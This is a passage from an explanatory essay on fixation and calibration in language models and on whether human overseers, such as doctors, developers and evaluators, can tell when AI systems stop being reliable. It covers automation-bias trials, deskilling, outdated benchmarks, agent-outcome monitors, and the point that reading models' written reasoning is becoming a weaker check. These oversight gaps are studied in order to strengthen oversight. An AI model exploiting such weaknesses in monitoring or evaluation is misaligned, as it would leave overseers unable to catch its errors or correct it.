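A year later, *Advances in LLM Reasoning Enable Flexibility in Clinical Problem-Solving* (Shidara, Prem and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on the same questions. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 75%, and three other models' scores did not differ significantly from the physicians'. With only five physicians, the comparison could easily miss a real difference in either direction. The original researchers had also put the questions online, so some models may have been trained on them.

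Shidara and colleagues also looked at the 20 questions that most of the physicians got wrong. Claude Opus 4.1 was consistently right on 55% of them and consistently wrong on 25%. The researchers take this as a sign that strong models may be less prone to fixation than people. But selecting the questions on which physicians did worst biases the comparison against them, just as selecting the model's worst questions would bias it against the model.

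A different test also suggests that reasoning helps. The Decoder's *LLMs struggle with clinical reasoning and are just matching patterns, study finds* describes an experiment in which researchers changed medical questions so that the right option was "none of the other answers". Accuracy fell by 37 percentage points for GPT-4o and by 9 for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model.

Models from the same period did well on the 100 questions but badly on the paired cases. They may be better at using a fact that rules out the familiar answer than one that only makes another answer more likely. For example, a patient without a brain can't have a brain bleed, whereas a past blood clot only raises the chance of an embolism. The two tests differ in too many other ways to show whether this explains the gap.

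### Saying that a formula fails, then using it

More recent evidence comes from physics. Ran, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Physical regime changes expose formula misuse in large language models*, collected 72 cases in which a standard formula works only under certain conditions. One concerns how much extra heat the atmosphere traps when carbon dioxide rises from a concentration $C_0$ to $C$. In watts per square metre, the answer is

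$$5.35 \ln\frac{C}{C_0}$$

For small rises, the simpler formula $5.35\,(C-C_0)/C_0$ is nearly as good, differing by less than 1% for a rise from 280 to 285 parts per million. For a doubling, however, it gives 5.35 instead of the correct 3.71.

The researchers wrote matched problems inside and outside each formula's valid range. Across 16 set-ups of openly available models, accuracy was 13 to 57 points lower outside the range. Depending on the set-up, 32% to 69% of the wrong answers were within 2% of the value the familiar formula gives, whereas careless arithmetic would have scattered them more widely.

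Ran and colleagues compared different kinds of help on 17 of the cases, using DeepSeek V4 Flash with its step-by-step reasoning switched off. Warning the model that the standard formula did not apply recovered only 1 to 8 points, while telling it the correct formula closed most of the gap.

| Help given | Correct answers outside the familiar range |
|---|---|
| None | 23% |
| A handbook of 60 formulas, including the right one | 54% |
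| The right formula alone | 97% |

They also asked this model whether the standard formula was valid for each problem. It answered no for 32% of the problems outside the range and 6% of those inside, so its judgements were somewhat informative. But its wrong answers matched the formula's value about equally often whether it had called the formula invalid (53%) or valid (52%).

*Recitation over Reasoning* (2025) found similar rigidity on school-level problems that have no solution. Models usually made up a solution. Hints and a worked example largely corrected this in GPT-4.5 Preview but not in DeepSeek-R1.

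In the physics study, switching on step-by-step reasoning raised the strongest models' scores on 46 textbook problems altered so that the usual method fails. DeepSeek V4 Flash went from 57% to 97% and GPT-5.5 from 78% to 99%. Reasoning seems to have overcome DeepSeek's fixation on the usual method, because without it the model scored 13 points lower on the altered problems than on the originals. GPT-5.5 had done equally well on both without reasoning, so its gain probably reflects better problem-solving in general. Reasoning did not reliably reduce fixation in smaller models. In Qwen3-8B, it widened the gap between problems inside and outside the valid range from 31 to 53 points.

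Ordinary training can make a model more accurate without making it better at judging whether a method applies. When Ran and colleagues rewarded two small models for correct answers, both learned to solve more of the problems outside the familiar range. But on the cases they had learned, they became worse at telling whether the standard formula applied, one by 10 points and the other by 15. Rewarding that judgement separately improved it, even for formulas absent from the training problems.

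### Habits picked up during a conversation

The models' fixation in these tests comes from training. Luchins's volunteers became fixated after a few minutes of practice, and the evidence that brief practice has the same effect on models is mixed.

*Is your LLM trapped in a Mental Set?* (Haq, Chhaya and colleagues, 2025) tested models on sums such as 7 + 5 + 9 = 7 + ?, where you can skip the sevens and add 5 and 9. The researchers first showed the models similar sums that need a longer method. People who practise the longer method tend to miss the shortcut, an effect known as a mental set. After seeing the examples, however, GPT-4o answered four of six sums correctly, up from two, in the same number of steps. The researchers still interpret their results as a sign of mental sets in models. With six sums per condition, the safest conclusion is that the examples did no obvious harm.

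Effects are stronger when a solution is already in the conversation. *Pigeonholing* (2026) gave models 50 attempts at each of five programming problems and counted how often they reproduced a given solution.

| Model | No earlier conversation | After five earlier turns | After the user suggested the solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.6 | 0 of 250 | 213 | 200 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0 of 250 | 51 | 150 |
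| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36 of 250 | 40 | 63 |

Repeating a user's suggestion isn't necessarily a fault, since the user may want that solution. Repeating errors is harder to justify. GPT-4.1's accuracy on a spatial reasoning test fell from 46% to 17% after two turns that contained mistakes.

Models can also be biased towards their own earlier answers. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked models for their confidence with and without a record of their first answer, which is impossible with people because they remember what they said. Models were more confident in an answer, and less likely to change it, when they could see that they had given it. But they also gave contrary advice far more weight than Bayes' rule would justify, whereas the baseball fans in Kang and Kim's experiments became more confident after criticism.

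### How far the comparison with people goes

Language models most resemble people showing the Einstellung effect in the mistakes they make. Given a physics problem outside the usual range, models often carry out the familiar routine correctly when the problem needs a different one, as Luchins's volunteers did with their jugs.

The comparison with chess masters is less useful for explaining why models make these errors. Every master who missed the short checkmate found it once the familiar one was gone, which showed that the familiar idea had been blocking it. Models often can't produce the better solution at all. Qwen3-8B gave no correct answer in 1,280 attempts at each of 14 physics cases, and a warning against the familiar formula rarely led any of the open models to the right one. Ran and colleagues point out that a model might still hold the missing formula in some form but fail to retrieve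 it. Either way, much of what looks like fixation in models may be a lack of usable knowledge.

The remedies for people and models also differ. The chess players who failed searched about as long as those who succeeded, while extra reasoning helps the strongest models a great deal. A user can also remove a habit that a model picked up in one conversation by starting another, but a person's habits can't be reset this way. Habits that a model learned in training remain until developers retrain it.

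### Confidence on unfamiliar questions

A model's wrong answer does less harm if the model also assigns it a low probability of being right. In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) trained two models from the AI company Cohere to state their confidence before reasoning and again after answering.

In training, each model tried every maths problem several times and stated its confidence before and after answering. The penalty was the squared gap between the stated confidence and a target, as in the Brier score. The target for confidence beforehand was the share of those attempts that succeeded, and the target for confidence afterwards was 100% for a correct answer and 0% for a wrong one. The researchers then tested the models, without further training, on new maths problems and three other sets of questions. These are the results for the smaller model's confidence after answering.

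| Questions | Accuracy | Expected calibration error, rewarded for correct answers only | Expected calibration error, CALIBER | AUROC, CALIBER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 78% | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.81 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 63% | 0.32 | 0.08 | 0.81 |
| GPQA (advanced science) | 38% | 0.61 | 0.09 | 0.59 |
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 5% | 0.79 | 0.30 | 0.67 |

The training clearly helped beyond maths. On SimpleQA, the model rewarded only for correct answers was about 84% confident and right 5% of the time, while the CALIBER version was about 35% confident, which is still seven times too high. The CALIBER version's calibration error on GPQA was fairly low, but its AUROC was only 0.59, so its confidence barely separated right answers from wrong ones, roughly like Ben's forecast of 40% every morning. The larger model did better on GPQA, with an error of 0.025 and an AUROC of 0.73,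 but its error on SimpleQA was 0.40.

Good calibration on familiar questions was also a poor guide to calibration elsewhere. When Finlay and colleagues swapped the two training targets, the smaller model's error on maths was slightly lower than the original version's, at 0.024, but its error on SimpleQA was much higher, at 0.53 compared with 0.30.

### Predicting whether an unfamiliar agent will succeed

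Confidence can also come from a separate program that monitors an AI system. Runs by AI agents that write software can be long and expensive, so developers would like to stop them once the outcome is clear. Cao (2026), in *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents*, tested a program that predicts success or failure from an agent's first steps and ends the run when it is at least 95% confident. The test used 4,989 runs by ten agents on 500 programming tasks. In each round, the program learned from nine agents' runs and predicted the outcomes of the tenth's.

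Its confidence was on average only 2 percentage points too high when it predicted success, but 11 points too high when it predicted failure. Much of the error in the failure predictions arose because some agents fail less often than others. Cao multiplied the odds to allow for each agent's actual success rate, which reduced the gap for failures to 4 points. The same correction fixes a disease forecast when the disease becomes rarer.

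Two larger errors remained. The program was 97% confident on average when it predicted that GPT-5 mini would succeed, but the agent succeeded in only 78% of those runs. The typical gap across repeated tests with different training agents was still 14 points after the base-rate correction. The corresponding gap for predictions that Claude Opus 4.6 would fail was 11 points. The gap was smaller for most agents. When one version of the program made predictions about two new agents, its errors for the two typically differed by only 2 to 4 points.

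Cao chose these two errors from 20 combinations of agent and outcome because they were large and consistent, then rechecked them on the same runs, so their true size may be somewhat smaller. A second set of tasks did not confirm either error. It could not have confirmed the one for GPT-5 mini, because the program never became confident enough to predict success for that agent on those tasks. Still, someone who relied on the program's good average would have stopped many of GPT-5 mini's runs in the false belief that they were almost certain to succeed.

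### Answers that go out of date

In all these tests the facts stayed the same and only the questions or agents changed. But a language model's training ends on a certain date, and some of what it learned becomes false after that. Suppose a model names the heads of 100 companies with 95% confidence in each answer, and 95 of the answers are right. Two years later, 20 of the companies have new heads. The model is now right about roughly 76, but its confidence is still 95% unless it has some indication that time has passed.

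Some methods for correcting a model's confidence would miss an outdated answer that the model gives consistently. Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026), in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, adjust confidence without knowing the right answers. They ask a model each question twice, check whether the answers agree, and use the pattern across many questions to set its confidence. This works well when a model wavers on questions it gets wrong, and it substantially improved calibration across nine models and five sets of questions. But the method's mathematical guarantee covers only the match between confidence and agreement, so a model that names the same former chief executive every time could still be given high confidence in that answer.

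A model might find the new name by searching the web, if it searches even when it is confident. It must then pick out the right information and use it, which can go wrong. With the physics handbook, DeepSeek V4 Flash had the correct formula available and still failed on almost half the problems. A model that gives too much weight to contrary advice might also abandon a correct answer because of a mistaken web page.

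Forecasting contests test whether AI systems can keep up with events that happen after their training. A score such as log loss depends on both calibration and discrimination, so a program that tied with professional forecasters wouldn't necessarily be as well calibrated as they were. But extreme overconfidence would make a tie unlikely. If a program gave a probability of 95% to events that happen 60% of the time, its average log loss would be 1.23, while a forecaster who gave 50% every time would score 0.69.

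## Can human overseers tell when an AI system has stopped being reliable?

Overseers often can't tell when an AI system has stopped being reliable, at least not from the cases they see in ordinary work. An overseer is a person or body responsible for checking an AI system and able to correct, limit or stop it. In experiments, people don't consistently trust an AI system less on the unfamiliar cases where it does worst, and even very experienced doctors follow wrong advice from AI. Overseers are experts too, so their habits can go out of date. They learn to trust a system while it works well, and may keep trusting it after it becomes unreliable.

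### Trust on unfamiliar cases

Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, expected people to notice when a model was out of its depth. With a model's help, participants predicted whether defendants would reoffend, or worked out someone's profession from a short biography. Some cases resembled the model's training data and others didn't. (If a model had learned from older defendants, for instance, the unfamiliar cases could be younger ones.)

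On reoffending, people agreed with the model less often when the cases were unfamiliar. They probably had some sense of its mistakes, because they also agreed less with its wrong answers. The drop in overall agreement wouldn't show this by itself, since agreement can fall just because the model is wrong more often. Suppose someone ignores the model and gets 60% of yes-or-no questions right, with errors unrelated to the model's. If the model's accuracy drops from 70% to 55%, their agreement with it falls from 54% to 51%, but their agreement with its wrong answers stays the same. On professions, where the researchers thought people might have better intuitions, people agreed with the model more on unfamiliar cases.

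Chiang and Yin (2021), in *You'd Better Stop!*, also found that people relied on a model more when the data were unfamiliar. *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (2022) calls this result surprising because the model did worse on such data. People may rely on the model more in unfamiliar cases because they are less sure of their own judgement too.

Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, found that when people aren't told how often a model is right, they judge it by how often it agrees with them on cases they feel sure of. This is reasonable up to a point, since a model that gets obvious cases wrong is probably unreliable. But it fails when the person and the model rely on the same outdated sign. If a bank clerk and a spam filter both still take careful spelling as a sign that an email is genuine, they let the same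 fraudulent emails through, and their agreement gives the clerk no reason to doubt the filter.

Even people who know that a model needs correcting tend to correct it by similar amounts everywhere. Suppose a sales model's forecasts are 2 units too low in familiar conditions and 10 too low in unfamiliar ones. Someone who adds 6 to every forecast is wrong by 4 units each time. *Warnings and Endorsements* tested for this pattern in an online experiment. Participants who faced a mix of familiar and unfamiliar cases were 143% to 176% further from the best possible predictions than participants who faced only one kind. This is much like system neglect in the urn experiments, where people gave similar answers in very different environments.

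A warning that a case was unusual reduced the error by 35% on average, and a message confirming that a case was normal reduced it by 28%. Using both reduced it by 49%, which left about half of it. Such messages also depend on somebody choosing the right definition of "unusual", as the tropical cyclone experiment showed.

### Doctors given wrong advice

In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product, which did not exist. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, gives the results.

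| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings with a correct suggestion | Correct ratings with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderate | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped a lot, but the most experienced group still got more than half of these cases wrong. Sánchez points out that no patient's care depended on the ratings and that real systems make far fewer errors. But a system that is wrong on 30% of cases should be easier to catch than one that is wrong on 2%, so the experiment may understate how often doctors accept a rare error.

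Overseers also have to notice when a system fails to flag something. In one study, ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 sets of images with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share they caught) was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. The study was small and deliberately included many AI errors, but it suggests that a missing prompt can mislead readers as badly as a wrong one.

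Training in AI doesn't stop people from being misled by AI errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians, all of whom had completed a 20-hour AI course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers had planted serious errors in the advice on three of the cases. That group scored 73% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for the other group, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points.

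The loss on the three faulty cases was probably about twice the average across all six, since the advice on the other three was sound. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, so the loss among those who did may have been larger still. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course helped a little or not at all.

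The doctors' confidence is a poor indicator of whether an AI system is wrong. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians diagnosed 62.5% of cases correctly when an AI system suggested the right answer and 40% when it suggested a wrong one. They were somewhat more confident with the system switched on, though the difference fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance, and their confidence didn't track whether the system was right.

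*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) reports an online fact-checking experiment in which people put less effort into their own judgement when the AI's prediction was confident. This saves time as long as the AI's confident predictions are also accurate ones. But when conditions change, a system can stay confident while its accuracy falls, as the satellite image models did under cloud. People would then be least careful in checking some of the cases that most need it.

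Replacing the AI with a human adviser wouldn't necessarily help. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice lowered physicians' accuracy about as much whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert.

### Trusting too little

Trusting AI less can also make overseers' decisions worse. Agarwal and colleagues found that people gave the AI's predictions too little weight overall, partly because they were overconfident in their own judgement. In the only randomised trial of open-ended diagnosis that Sánchez found, 50 physicians scored 76% with access to GPT-4 and 74% without it. The model alone scored 92%, so the physicians evidently failed to use a lot of good advice.

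*Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* shows why people might learn to defer to AI. Clinicians diagnosed each image on their own before seeing the AI's answer, which differed from theirs in 499 of 1,300 assessments.

| What the clinician did after disagreeing | Assessments | Final diagnosis correct |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's answer | 395 | 96% |
| Rejected it | 104 | 32% |

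Overall, clinicians corrected 384 errors after seeing the AI's answers and changed 46 correct diagnoses to wrong ones. Professors rejected the AI's answer more often than junior staff, but they were right in only 42% of those cases. Any clinician who studied these results would sensibly decide to reject the AI's answers less often. That would be a good decision for as long as the AI stayed that accurate.

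People can also lose trust too quickly. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, found ten that described over-reliance and related biases, but also some in which clinicians' trust collapsed after they saw errors, even though the system was performing as expected. If a tool has always been wrong in 5% of cases, one visible error is hardly evidence that it has become less reliable.

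*To Err Is AI!* (He, Bharos and Gadiraju, 2024) tested whether practice at finding an AI's faults teaches people when to trust it. Its 234 participants had to spot fake hotel reviews with advice from an AI. Some first practised on eight reviews, judging whether the AI's advice was right and correcting its explanations. They became no better at judging the AI and only relied on it less, much as the intelligence analysts' calibration course lowered their confidence without showing them where they were likely to be wrong. The AI was right in only half of the practice cases but 80% of the later ones, so the practice may have given participants an accurate view of a less reliable system.

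A plain warning may work better. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* found that, in a medical classification task with 175 students, such a warning made people less likely to adopt an AI's bias.

### Does relying on AI wear away the skill needed to check it?

During a colonoscopy, doctors look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. AI tools that highlight possible growths on the screen help them find more. In one randomised trial of 685 patients, doctors found at least one adenoma in 54.8% of patients with AI and 40.4% without it. But doctors who get used to the highlights may look less carefully when there are none.

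Budzyń and colleagues studied this at four Polish centres and published the results in The Lancet Gastroenterology and Hepatology in 2025. They looked only at colonoscopies done without AI, and compared the three months before the centres introduced AI with the three months after. All 19 doctors were experienced.

| | Colonoscopies without AI | Patients with an adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
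| After AI arrived | 648 | 22.4% |

The fall of 6 percentage points had a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. Adjusting for other recorded factors hardly changed the result. The adjusted odds after AI arrived were 0.69 times what they had been before, which would correspond to a fall from 28.4% to 21.5%.

The main objection is that the researchers didn't randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI. As Sánchez notes, the patients may have differed between the two periods in unrecorded ways, and the time of year or some other trend could have affected the results. Three months is also too short to show whether the decline lasts. Even if AI caused it, the doctors may have lost some skill or just been paying less attention, and attention should be easier to recover. The study also measured how well doctors find growths without AI, which isn't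 quite the same as how well they would notice an AI tool missing one.

I think the most useful lesson is how hard this decline would have been to notice.

The doctors did an average of 34 unaided colonoscopies each after AI was introduced. At the old rate, a doctor would have found adenomas in about ten of those patients, and at the new rate in about eight. Chance often moves the number by two or three, so the decline only became visible when the researchers pooled all 19 doctors' results.

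### What developers believed about their own speed

Software developers had similar difficulty judging how AI affected their own productivity, though they might seem well placed to do so. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) describes a randomised trial run by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Sixteen developers worked through 246 tasks on software projects they knew well, and a random draw decided whether they could use AI on each task.

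| A task that takes 100 minutes without AI | Minutes with AI |
|---|---|
| Developers' forecast beforehand | 76 |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 80 |
| Measured result | 119 |

The developers were slower with AI but still believed afterwards that it had made them faster. They knew roughly how long each task had taken, but they never saw how long the same task would have taken without AI, and no amount of experience provides that comparison.

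In February 2026, METR reported on a follow-up trial with newer tools. Developers from the first trial now seemed to take about 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited ones about 4% less, though both results were also consistent with no effect. Many developers held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, so the trial probably missed some of the work on which AI helped most.

So the 2025 figure is a poor guide to current tools, and developers who say AI speeds them up may well be right by now. But their belief is weak evidence of a speedup, because they believed the same thing when it was false. The follow-up also shows that a comparison group gets harder to recruit as people come to depend on AI.

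### Tests that go out of date

Overseers who can't trust their impressions can turn to formal tests, but these also become less reliable over time. *Identifying the Context Shift between Test Benchmarks and Production Data* (2022) warned that fixed tests overstate how well models will do in practice, partly because the questions can leak into training data.

SWE-bench Verified is a widely used test in which models fix real bugs in open-source software. According to Epoch AI's September 2026 page on the benchmark, OpenAI concluded in February that the test had lost its value. Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the automatic checks that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions.

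Together, these two faults can reverse a ranking. Suppose a test has 500 problems and the checks for 50 of them reject correct solutions that differ from the published ones. A flawless programmer who has never seen the problems could then score as little as 90%, while a weaker model that has memorised the published solutions could score 95%. Near the top of the scale, a higher score might therefore reflect leaked answers rather than greater skill.

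A developer's assessment of its own systems can also become outdated. In November 2026, METR reviewed an August risk report from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and found that it understated how much the company's AI research was accelerating. Reading a model's written reasoning is also becoming a less reliable check, because newer models can solve more hard problems without writing out their reasoning.

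### What overseers can do, and what it costs

Overseers can make a habit of recording their own judgement before seeing the AI's, which takes little effort. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) reanalysed an experiment in which some people estimated a risk first and could revise it after seeing the AI's recommendation, while others saw the recommendation from the start. The first group's reliance on the AI was closer to the ideal. The evidence is modest, because the original researchers had drawn the opposite conclusion.

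Recording a judgement first also produces useful data. The middle ear study could count accepted and rejected advice only because clinicians had recorded a diagnosis before seeing it. Developers could also write down how long they expect a task to take, then flip a coin to decide whether to use AI.

Asking readers to judge an image before seeing the AI's assessment takes extra time. In a large Swedish trial of breast screening that Sánchez describes, AI support cut the work of reading images by 44% and raised the number of cancers found from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women. Asking for a prior judgement on every image could use up much of that saving, but asking for it on one image in ten would preserve most of the saving and still build up a record of readers' independent judgements.

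There is less evidence for regular practice without AI. The Polish study gives a reason to try it but didn't test whether practice restores the skill. Sánchez proposes audits of unaided performance and accepts that they need testing first. Practising without AI could also harm patients. If AI helps as much as it did in the trial with 685 patients, doctors who do 100 colonoscopies without it will miss adenomas in about 14 people who would otherwise have had one found. Practising on recorded procedures with known findings would avoid this. Recordings would also make better audits, because reliably detecting a fall in adenoma detection from 28% to 22% in ordinary work takes about 800 colonoscopies in each period.

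Fresh test cases help with both leaked answers and overseers' habits. Evaluators can test a model on problems written after its training ended, and test overseers by planting known errors, as the researchers did in the trials with doctors. The main difficulty is the expert time required, such as the physicians' checks on the paired cases in MedEinst, and test cases lose their value once they leak. Planted errors also test overseers only on the kinds of failure that someone thought to include.

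A good evaluation result could expire unless someone repeats the test. Al-Horani and Tadesse (2026), in *Continuous assurance for AI-driven clinical decision support systems*, propose such rules for hospitals. A review would follow if a tool's AUROC fell by more than 5%, its calibration slope moved by more than 20%, or more than six months had passed. They haven't tested these limits, but Kopanitsa's four hospital tools give some idea of how the limits would work. The changes below are from before launch to after the first six months of use.

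| Tool | Fall in AUROC | Fall in calibration slope | Limit crossed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (intensive care) | 4.9% | 30% | slope |
| B (sepsis) | 6.3% | 30% | both |
| C (clinic diagnosis) | 2.4% | 17% | neither |
| D (scans) | 8.1% | 14% | AUROC |

In the first six months, none of the four tools would have crossed either limit, although A and B had already lost a good deal of calibration. The time limit would have triggered a review of all four. Overseers might have noticed a problem earlier by counting missing inputs, at least for A and B.

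Al-Horani and Tadesse also recommend retraining every 6 to 12 months on at least 5,000 patient encounters. That seems less wise as a general rule, because small hospitals may not have enough cases, and updating a sound tool can make it worse. An expired evaluation is a reason to test the tool again, and the results can show whether it needs repair. The right interval also depends on how fast things change. METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. At that pace, a test that used to stay informative for a year might stay informative for six months.

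An expiry date doesn't help if the first evaluation was wrong, which is where outside review matters most. Hundreds of American hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model before anyone independent had evaluated it. A later independent study of 38,455 hospital stays found that the model had an AUROC of 0.63. It missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, and only 12% of its alerts were correct. The doctors and nurses using it would have had difficulty noticing this pattern, because they saw one patient at a time and missed cases produced no alert.

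Other AI models can provide a cheaper second opinion. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 physicians diagnosed six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1 that contained planted errors in three of them. Half of the physicians also saw the model's general accuracy on standard tests and a traffic light for each case, based on three other models' ratings of the advice. They scored 7.6 points higher than the rest, with a confidence interval of 1.4 to 13.9. The trial can't separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the accuracy figure. There was also no particular reason to expect the other models to share the planted errors. If a treatment guideline changed after all the models' training ended, they could all approve the same outdated advice, and the light would be green.

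Human reviewers avoid some of those shared errors, but they need access, which the company under review often controls. METR saw internal data for its estimate of Anthropic's progress. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because publishing it could speed up other developers. That may be a good reason, but everyone else has to trust METR's judgement without being able to check it.
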